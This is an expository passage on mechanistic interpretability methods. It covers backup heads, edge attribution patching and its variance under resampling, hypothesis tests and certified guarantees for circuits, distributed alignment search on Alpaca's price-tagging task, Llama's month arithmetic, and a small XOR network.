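Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching in both directions, because noising detects the heads of an AND circuit and denoising detects those of an OR circuit. Mueller agrees and suggests extending the idea to cases without paired prompts by injecting a high activation into a component that is normally inactive. To find a backup for a known component, researchers can also test each candidate twice, once with the known component intact and once with it removed. Gong and colleagues rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed. In the toy OR circuit, removing B has no effect while A is present but causes a drop of 4 once A is absent. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on single components of the intact model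 can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant component, which puts the two in one equivalence class until someone removes the primary heads.

On the indirect object task, this method ranked a randomly chosen documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, which is better evidence for the method.

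Testing single components in both directions still fails for some combinations of gates. Suppose four heads produce a logit difference of $4\max(\min(a, b), \min(c, d))$, so that either pair suffices but each pair needs both members. Corrupting any one head in the clean run leaves the output at 4, and restoring any one head in the corrupted run leaves it at 0. All four heads look irrelevant in both directions, and a conditional search has no known primary head to start from. Testing pairs would expose them, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test. Mueller suggests developing search methods first on toy models with built-in redundancy, where the right answer is known.

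## How much a discovered circuit changes when the data are resampled

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object circuit by hand, head by head. Later researchers have mostly automated the search and run it over edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and patching each one takes a separate forward pass for every prompt. The most common automated methods therefore estimate the effects from gradients and keep the edges with the largest estimates as the circuit. This circuit depends on the sample of prompts as well as the model, so it matters how much a different sample would change it.

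### Scoring edges with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) treats the loss as roughly linear in the value that an edge carries. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the clean prompt $s$ and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. The score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$, and the loss is usually the task metric with its sign flipped. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the network, which is the whole reason for the approximation.

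A slope taken at one point is misleading where the loss is flat. Suppose the metric is $\min(a, 1)$, with $a = 2$ on the clean prompt and $a = 0$ on the corrupted one. Corrupting $a$ raises the loss by 1, but the slope at $a = 2$ is zero, so EAP gives a score of zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the two prompts' token embeddings, $z'$ and $z$. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores an edge as

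$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

They used $m = 5$. If $a$ changes linearly with the embeddings, the five points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope of the loss is −1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is −0.4 and the score is $-2 \times -0.4 = 0.8$, close to the true value of 1.

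The researcher builds a circuit by keeping the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores, or by choosing edges with a greedy search, and then prunes components left with no inputs or no outputs. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. On many of their six tasks, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP, though circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes better than both.

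### The variance analysis

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe this procedure as an estimator. If $S(e, x, x')$ is the indirect effect of edge $e$ on prompt $x$ with corrupted partner $x'$, the estimand for each edge is its average over the population of prompt pairs $\mathcal{D}$, and the circuit $C$ is what a selection rule $\mathcal{A}$ with settings $\Lambda$ makes of the estimates:

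$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[S(e, x, x')\big], \qquad C = \mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat S(e)\}, \Lambda\big)$$

Méloux and colleagues first patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, prompt by prompt, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They take this as a sign that the signal is very weak, but the figures are for single prompts. When effects are averaged over 100 prompts, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to tell a strong edge from a useless one, but not to rank hundreds of edges of similar strength, which a cut-off requires.

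They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a model from Meta with about a billion parameters) and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were the indirect object task, subject–verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. They varied the data in three ways: 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts; new datasets from the same generator; and paraphrased prompts. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average Jaccard index over pairs of circuits was as follows.

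| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
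| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Two circuits of 20 edges that share 16 have a Jaccard index of 0.67. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is at least 0.8 under the bootstrap. Only GPT-2 small on the agreement task reaches this threshold, probably because nearly every setting they tried there returned a single-edge circuit.

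The gap between the bootstrap and the other columns is doubtful evidence for their conclusion that the mechanism is less sensitive to changes of wording than to sampling noise. A new dataset has sampling noise too, and at the same size it should disturb the circuit about as much as a bootstrap sample does. The error rates also suggest that the experiments differed in some other way. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object task, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model's answer on 66% of prompts, against 15% for circuits from new datasets. The circuit from the original data already disagreed with it on 65%, so the bootstrap did not cause the failures. Low overlap among circuits that do not work is not very informative. The greater-than results are more worrying, because the Llama circuits had an error of about 21% and still overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.42.

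Changing the method's settings on fixed data had effects at least as large. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, one configuration replaced activations with their averages and summed the scores over prompts, which gave a circuit of 28 edges. Another used corrupted activations and the median score, which gave 10 edges. The Jaccard index between the two circuits was 0.086, which implies three shared edges. The highest possible index for circuits of these sizes is 0.36. Their error rates were almost the same, at 19% and 20%.

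In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied resampling, aggregation, intervention, scoring and pruning together and collected 330 greater-than circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of those 464 were in at least 10% of the circuits, and a handful were in more than 80%. So the method repeatedly finds the same small region of the network, but the circuits differ in which edges from that region they include. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a similarity index that weighted edges by importance might show much more agreement.

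These experiments mix several kinds of change. Bootstrapping does not change the estimand. Swapping EAP for EAP-IG gives a different approximation to the same effects, but replacing activations with averages instead of corrupted values changes the effects being estimated. So does varying the strength of the random noise used to corrupt the prompt embeddings, which the researchers did from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the noise strength, and the relative spread in their overlap peaked at around 0.2. This is a reason to report the noise level, but circuits found at different levels can both be correct, since they describe the model's response to disturbances of different sizes.

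### Sampling variance and non-identifiability

Sampling variance can change which edges a circuit includes. Suppose a circuit has 20 edges, of which 19 are certain to be selected and the last is whichever of two candidates scores higher. The candidates' true average effects are 0.50 and 0.48, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, and their errors are independent. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge gets the higher score about 29% of the time. With 1,000 prompts this falls to about 4%, and with 10,000 it practically never happens.

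If both true effects are instead exactly 0.50, the estimates still become more precise with more prompts, but each edge ranks higher half the time at any sample size. Although both effects are identifiable, they don't determine which edge belongs in the circuit of 20, because they are equal.

| Prompts per sample | Average overlap, effects 0.50 and 0.48 | Average overlap, both 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
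| 100 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

At 100 prompts the two cases look almost the same, and only the trend as the number of prompts grows distinguishes them. Méloux and colleagues did not vary the number of prompts, and they say that the amount of instability they found is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes fell into separate clusters, as expected if several distinct circuits fit, but a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern.

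Stability under resampling does not prove that a circuit is unique. If two components copy the same input and feed the output in the same way, their edges get identical scores on every prompt. A program that sorts edges by score will then break the tie by the order in which it happens to list them, which is the same on every resample. The resampled circuits can therefore have an overlap of 1.00 even though the choice between the two components is arbitrary.

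### Testing a circuit against a null hypothesis

A different approach is to test whether a given circuit has the properties claimed for it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed five such tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, mostly with a threshold of 0.9 and a significance level of 5%.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Rejection shows | Rejection does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
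| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on a random prompt with a probability within 0.1 of one half | One of the two is systematically better | That the gap is large |
| Independence | The model's score with the circuit knocked out is independent of its normal score | Something outside the circuit carries task information | That the remainder could do the task |
| Minimality, for each edge | Removing the edge matters more than removing an edge from a randomly added path, with probability above 0.9 | The edge is unnecessary | That all such edges can go at once |
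| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit with probability below 0.9 | It beats most random circuits | That no other circuit is as faithful |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one with probability at most 0.9 | It matters more than most random circuits | That it contains everything the task needs |

The tests of equivalence, independence and minimality take the ideal property as the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject it. Passing is weak support, because almost any circuit would pass a test with too few prompts, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. But with enough prompts, a circuit fails because of a trivial imperfection.

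Shi and colleagues tested two circuits compiled into transformers from known programs, which passed, and four that researchers had found in trained models. All four of the latter failed the equivalence test. The indirect object circuit outscored GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the others outscored their models on 3% to 10%. Of these four, only the circuit for induction (repeating a sequence seen earlier in the text) passed the independence test. The indirect object and greater-than circuits also failed the minimality test, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the first and 50% from the second with little loss of faithfulness.

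The indirect object and greater-than circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so chance is not a credible explanation of their scores. But this is a weak test, because two incompatible circuits can both pass it easily, and it gives no reason to prefer either. In the partial necessity test, corrupting the whole of GPT-2 small unexpectedly did less damage on these two tasks than corrupting the circuit alone, though this effect disappeared under zero ablation.

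Shi and colleagues hold the network fixed and randomise the circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes holding the method fixed and randomising the network. The null hypothesis is that the explanation's score, $T_{\text{obs}}$, is the kind of score the method would also get from a network of the same architecture without the learned computation. One reruns the method on $B$ randomised networks and computes

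$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach $p = 0.048$. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues tried the test on probes. The result was negative for film reviews, but it is not always negative. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places fairly well from the raw token embeddings ($R^2$ about 0.45) and somewhat less well after randomised layers (about 0.38). Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than those on the randomised ones.

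Rejecting this null hypothesis would show that training produced something that makes the circuit fit better than chance structure would, but not that the circuit is the only one that fits. A faithfulness score that divides by the gap between clean and corrupted performance also needs care, because that gap would be close to zero in an untrained network, which has no real preference for "Mary" over "John".

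### What the provable guarantees cover

Two works from 2026 offer guarantees in place of tests. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start from any discovery method, such as EAP-IG, and rerun it on many random subsamples, deleting each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. A component that the method includes in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs is certified "in", one that it excludes equally often is certified "out", and on the rest the procedure abstains. With a chosen level of confidence, the certified decisions stay the same for every dataset that differs from the original by at most

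$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, that is four edits. Raising $p_{\text{del}}$ to 0.99 gives 50, but then each run sees only about 1% of the data. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than the uncertified ones and were at least as accurate.

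The estimand here is the decision of the voting procedure, so a discovery method that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would get a perfect certificate. The certificate is also not a confidence interval for the population circuit, because a radius of a few edits does not cover a fresh sample of prompts, in which every example may be new.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a guarantee about faithfulness. They use software that proves bounds on a network's output to certify that

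$$\big\| f_C(z \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(z) \big\|_p \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

where $f_G$ is the model, $f_C$ the circuit with everything outside it fixed at $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{Z}$ a set of small continuous regions around chosen inputs. A companion guarantee holds the input fixed and covers every replacement value that the outside components could take on inputs from such a region. So the estimand is the worst-case error over a region, where the usual faithfulness score is an average over a sample. Their experiments were on vision models, and prompts made of discrete tokens have no obvious equivalent of a small region around an image.

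Hadad and colleagues also prove that some search procedures return circuits that are minimal in a stated sense, but their toy example shows that a minimal circuit need not be unique. Six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or, and the network combines them with exclusive or to output $x_2$. The first component alone is a perfect circuit, and so is any pair of one $x_1$ component and one $x_1 \oplus x_2$ component. This makes five perfect circuits from which nothing can be removed. Choosing the smallest gives a unique answer here, but it could not separate the two copying nodes in the earlier toy system. For such ties, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class instead of one arbitrary member.

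## Testing an algorithm against a model: distributed alignment search and the price-tagging task in Alpaca

Researchers who find a circuit know which components matter for a task, but they still have to work out what those components compute. In causal abstraction, they instead start by writing down an algorithm that could do the task, then test whether some part of the network behaves like each of the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

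Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) say in *Interpretability at Scale* that they were the first to try this on a large general-purpose language model. They used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. In each prompt, they instructed the model to say yes only if an item cost between two prices, such as $2.50 and $7.50, and then gave an amount. Alpaca answered this "price tagging" task correctly 85% of the time.

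### Intervening and mapping in either order

One algorithm for the task has two Boolean (true-or-false) variables. $L$ is true if the amount is above the lower bound, $R$ is true if it is below the upper bound, and the answer is yes if both are true. The algorithm and the network are both structural causal models, so a researcher can intervene on either.

A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. It is obvious for inputs and outputs, where the text "2.50" stands for a number and the token "Yes" stands for true. For $L$ and $R$, the researcher has to discover which part of which activation to read, and which of its values count as true. The algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is a causal abstraction of the network $\mathcal{N}$ under this map if, for every input $x$ and every permitted intervention $I \leftarrow i$,

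$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Intervening in the network and then translating the result (left) must give the same state as translating first and then making the matching intervention in the algorithm (right).

Geiger and colleagues build their theory on the "exact transformations" of Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), which specify when the mechanisms of one causal model realise those of another. Beckers and Halpern (2019) defined abstraction by two conditions, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) restates for networks: the map from network to algorithm must reach every state of the algorithm, and the interventions on the algorithm must be exactly those that correspond to interventions on the network. These conditions still permit a map that mixes all the parts of the network together, so researchers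 usually ask for a constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own part of the network.

### Swapping one variable between two prompts

Nobody can check every intervention, so researchers test a sample of one kind, the interchange intervention. It sets a variable in the network or the algorithm to the value that variable takes on a different input. The input being run is called the base, and the input that supplies the value is called the source. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed that the abstraction relation holds when interchange interventions on matched variables have equivalent effects.

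Wu and colleagues give an example in which both prompts have the answer no:

| | $L$ | $R$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1.50, bounds 2.50 and 7.50 | False | True | No |
| Source: 9.50, bounds 3.50 and 8.50 | True | False | No |
| Base with $L$ from the source | True | True | Yes |
| Base with $R$ from the source | False | False | No |

To test a proposed location for $L$, the researcher patches that part of Alpaca's activation from the source run into the base run. The algorithm predicts that the patched run will output "Yes". This is a hard test to pass because neither prompt produces "Yes" by itself, and a patch that only carried over the source's answer would give "No".

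Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output. For a variable $X$, a matching part $\Pi_X$ of the network and a set $\mathcal{P}$ of base and source pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(b, s) \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow s}(b)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\Big]$$

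where the subscript $\leftarrow s$ means "set to its value on the source". Middling scores are hard to interpret. Suppose the patched part carries the source's final answer instead of $L$, and that amounts fall below, inside and above the bounds equally often. Of the nine combinations of base and source, the patch gives the wrong result in three: when the source is inside and the base above, and when the source is above and the base is either below or inside. The IIA is 67%, although this part of the network doesn't represent $L$ at all.

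### Learning where to look

Early work matched each variable with its own group of neurons, which fails for a network like the rotated copy described earlier. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to report whether both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees,

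$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), then moving the first input across should turn the answer to "true".

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with $h_1$ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
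| Base with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Swapping the neuron $h_1$ gives the wrong answer, but undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and reapplying the rotation gives the right one. The algorithm is an abstraction of this network, but only in coordinates that don't correspond to single neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such coordinates by gradient descent:

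1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable should occupy.
2. Start with $k$ random perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix $R$.
3. Run the base and the source, and replace the base activation $h_b$ with $h_b + R(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b)$. This swaps the part of the activation that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone.
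4. Let the network finish, and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the answer that the algorithm predicts for the same swap.
5. Adjust $R$ to reduce the loss, with the network's weights frozen, and repeat with other pairs.
6. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The original version of DAS learns a full orthogonal matrix, which rotates the activation without stretching it, and swaps $k$ of the rotated coordinates, with the same effect. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) had used a similar loss to train a network's weights until the network followed a chosen algorithm, whereas DAS trains only the map.

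Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% in two experiments, but only in the first did the subspaces represent a relation without representing the items it relates. In that experiment, a network had to determine whether two pairs of items had the same relation, equal or unequal, and its subspaces represented "these two are equal" without representing the items themselves. In the second, a language model had to determine whether one sentence implied another that differed from it by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved like the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal", but further analysis showed that it contained separate representations of the two words. Swapping both words has the same effect on the answer as swapping the truth value, so even a perfect IIA didn't show that the model had already compared the words at that point.

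### Four algorithms for Alpaca

DAS requires a choice of $k$, and an Alpaca activation has 4,096 dimensions. Wu and colleagues made the size learnable, in a version they called Boundless DAS. Each variable gets a stretch of the rotated coordinates between two boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$, and a mask determines how much of coordinate $i$ to take from the source:

$$M_j(i) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

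The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how gradual the boundaries are. If the boundaries are at 0 and 300 and $\beta$ is 50, as it is at the start of training, the mask is 0.86 at coordinate 100 and 0.27 at coordinate 350, so the gradient indicates whether moving a boundary would help. By the end of training, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the two values are practically 1 and 0. For the final test, the researchers rounded every mask value to 0 or 1.

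They searched seven layers between 0 and 30, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They trained on 20,000 examples, tested on 1,000 others and kept the best of three random starts. The table gives the highest IIA over all layers and positions, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Variable or variables matched | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
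|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | $L$ only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | $L$ and $R$ | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the two bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds as a pair | 0.72 | 0.60 |

All four algorithms solve the task perfectly, so only interventions can distinguish them. For example, the base amount might be 3.00 with bounds 2.50 and 7.50, and the source amount 5.00 with bounds 3.50 and 8.50. Swapping $L$ leaves the answer at yes, because both amounts are above their lower bounds. Swapping the pair of bounds changes it to no, because 3.00 is below 3.50. Swapping the mid-point also changes it to no, because the base amount is 3.00 away from the source's mid-point of 6.00, which is more than half the width of the base's bracket (2.50).

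The successful algorithms' scores also followed a clearer pattern across layers and tokens. The two-boundary algorithm reached 0.83 in layer 10, at a token just after the amount. Scores dropped at the next few tokens and were high again at the final token in the upper layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes the comparisons around layer 10 and later copies the results to the position where it has to answer. The two unsuccessful algorithms scored somewhat above the baseline at every position, with no such pattern.

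A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has about 16.8 million entries, enough to raise the worry that it fits accidents of the training prompts. The researchers ran several controls:

- **Random rotation.** At the same token in layer 10, the two-boundary score fell from 0.83 to 0.53.
- **New bounds.** They learned a subspace for $L$ with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49 and tested it with 2.51 and 5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 before and 0.95 after. Both brackets are 3 dollars wide, so this was a mild change.
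- **Irrelevant text.** With twenty random opening sentences, such as one about fireflies arranging light shows, the IIA was 0.83.
- **New answer words.** It was also 0.83 when the model had to say "True" or "False". The scores dropped mainly in the top layers at the final token, where the model is probably already preparing the particular word.
- **Wrong answers.** On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the two-boundary algorithm still reached 0.71, and it reached 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca got right.
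- **Random weights.** In the first layer of an untrained LLaMA, the search found subspaces with an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer (66%). The score fell to 0% on the researchers' tests with changed prompts, and on another untrained copy.

The last control is reassuring for Alpaca, since the subspaces DAS found there still worked when the prompts changed. It also shows that testing IIA on held-out pairs from the same distribution isn't enough, because a meaningless subspace in an untrained network passed that test as well as a constant guess did.

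### What a high score establishes

Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. More exactly, it would establish that on the sampled pairs, swapping this subspace at this layer and position changes the model's answer as the algorithm predicts. Alpaca's scores were lower, but a model that is right 85% of the time can't be expected to agree much more often with an algorithm that never errs. (The 0.90 for the left boundary is possible because a swap occasionally puts the model in a better state.)

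Other algorithms may agree with the model equally well. The algorithms in the first two rows of the table are compatible, because the left-boundary algorithm leaves the upper check inside its last step. But the researchers tried only four algorithms, and a fifth that is incompatible with both could fit as well. The learned subspaces also occupied 5–10% of the activation, or about 200 to 400 dimensions, although a single truth value needs only one. They may well contain more than the truth value, as the subspace for "dog entails mammal" did.

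The scores apply only to the locations searched, which started at the amount, after the prompt had stated both bounds. Alpaca must get the bounds from those earlier tokens, so it must represent them there in some form, and the low score for bracket identity isn't evidence against a "bracket" variable at those positions. A high score doesn't establish where the model represents a variable either, because patching a subspace can sometimes produce the right answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

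The inputs were also narrow. All prices were below 10 dollars, and the bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. Even within the range, an average over pairs can hide whole groups of prompts on which the algorithm fails.

### Sorting inputs by whether the abstraction holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, devised a way to find such groups. They swap the subspace between every two prompts in a sample, in both directions, and connect the two prompts if both swaps give the result the algorithm predicts. Then they look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

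For the subspace with an IIA of 67%, for example, prompts with amounts below or inside the bounds would all be connected to one another, and prompts with amounts above the bounds would form a second group. $R$ is true throughout the first group and false throughout the second. A researcher who noticed this could infer that the subspace carries the final answer, which follows $L$ only as long as $R$ stays the same.

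Li and colleagues used this reasoning to build an algorithm step by step. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each $o$ is a simple condition on the input, and started with only the hypothesis that some subspace carries the answer. DAS found an early candidate with an IIA of about 0.78. It worked within the group of prompts where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false and the answer therefore equalled $o_3$. So they made "$o_1$ and $o_2$" a separate variable, repeated the procedure on it and recovered the whole formula. They conclude that the network doesn't use the logically equivalent "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)".

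They also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, on prompts that list ten people filling containers with drinks and then ask who filled a particular container. They hypothesized that the model looks up the answer by its place in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected, and the prompts on which the hypothesis held mostly asked about the first three places or the last. Choosing the prompts on which a hypothesis works guarantees a high score on them, so the important test is on new prompts. The IIA was 90% on new prompts selected by place in the list, and 98% on those a classifier selected using features inside the model.

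A third experiment is less convincing as a partial success. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city, and the IIA was only 14.3%. The procedure picked out English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities as groups with an IIA of about 98%. But replacing the language of one English-speaking city with that of another should change nothing, so a subspace with no role in the model would also pass that test. The researchers read the result as a failure to find a general language variable.

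### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used interventions to distinguish between two algorithms that Llama-3.1-8B might use to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent months as points on a circle, so the model might move half a turn around it. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

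They ran DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. At the last token, subspaces for the starting month and for the number of months to add each had an IIA above 95% just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and a subspace for the answer emerged. The other tasks showed a similar pattern. This result locates the computation but fits both algorithms, because both combine a month and a number into an answer.

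To test whether Llama adds around a circle of months, Feucht and colleagues moved the answer subspace from the August question into an unrelated addition prompt. The patched model distinguished sums of 3 and 15, which a model that added around the circle could not do, since both mean March. It gave the predicted sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting an "echo" in which it gave 114 instead, and the patch never made it name a month. Even on months questions that Llama had answered wrongly, the patch produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In the opposite direction, a patch from "6+8=" into a months question made the model answer February. Such patches worked at least 40% of the time on all three cyclic tasks, and on months about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch.

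Llama seems to store the sum as positions on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 is at position 4, which is why the researchers call this base-10 addition. They attributed most of the computation in that MLP to 28 neurons. Setting those to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. The account covers one model and questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how Llama turns 14 into February.

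### How DAS compares with other methods

One part of *MIB* tests methods for locating a given variable. Besides DAS, it includes a learned mask that picks individual neurons, a mask that picks features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary), and simply swapping the whole activation. These are some of the IIA scores in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

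| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, Llama-3.1-8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city, Llama-3.1-8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2-2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Carried 1 in addition, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
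| Carried 1 in addition, Gemma-2-2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS usually has the highest average, which is expected because it is the only method here that uses the algorithm to construct its directions. The others use the algorithm only to choose among directions they already have. The 100% for swapping a whole activation shows that an output variable can be easy to score well on. In a late layer, the last token's activation already contains the answer letter, so swapping the whole activation swaps the letter too.

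The "carried 1" comes from the school method of addition. If the carry in 17 + 25 is replaced with the one from 30 + 47, which has none, the algorithm predicts 32 instead of 42. Gemma's scores were at chance and Llama's were not much better. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly. Feucht and colleagues found that the same Llama model stores a sum as positions on several circles, which gives some support to the first explanation because a sum stored this way doesn't obviously need a separate carry.

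Later entries to the benchmark improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that used non-linear functions in training were substantially better at locating variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also defines DAS with any learnable invertible function in place of the rotation. But a more flexible map can fit more algorithms to the same network, so a high IIA from one is weaker evidence than the same score from a rotation.

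## Counting every explanation of a small network that computes XOR

Wu and colleagues tried only four algorithms on Alpaca, but researchers can test nearly every explanation of a network with a dozen neurons or fewer. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They split an explanation into the algorithm the network runs and the place in the network where each step happens.

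The main example is a multilayer perceptron that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output.

### Two formulas for one function

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", here are two ways to compute XOR:

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad\qquad (A \land \lnot B) \lor (\lnot A \land B)$$

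The first amounts to "at least one, but not both", and the second to "A without B, or B without A".

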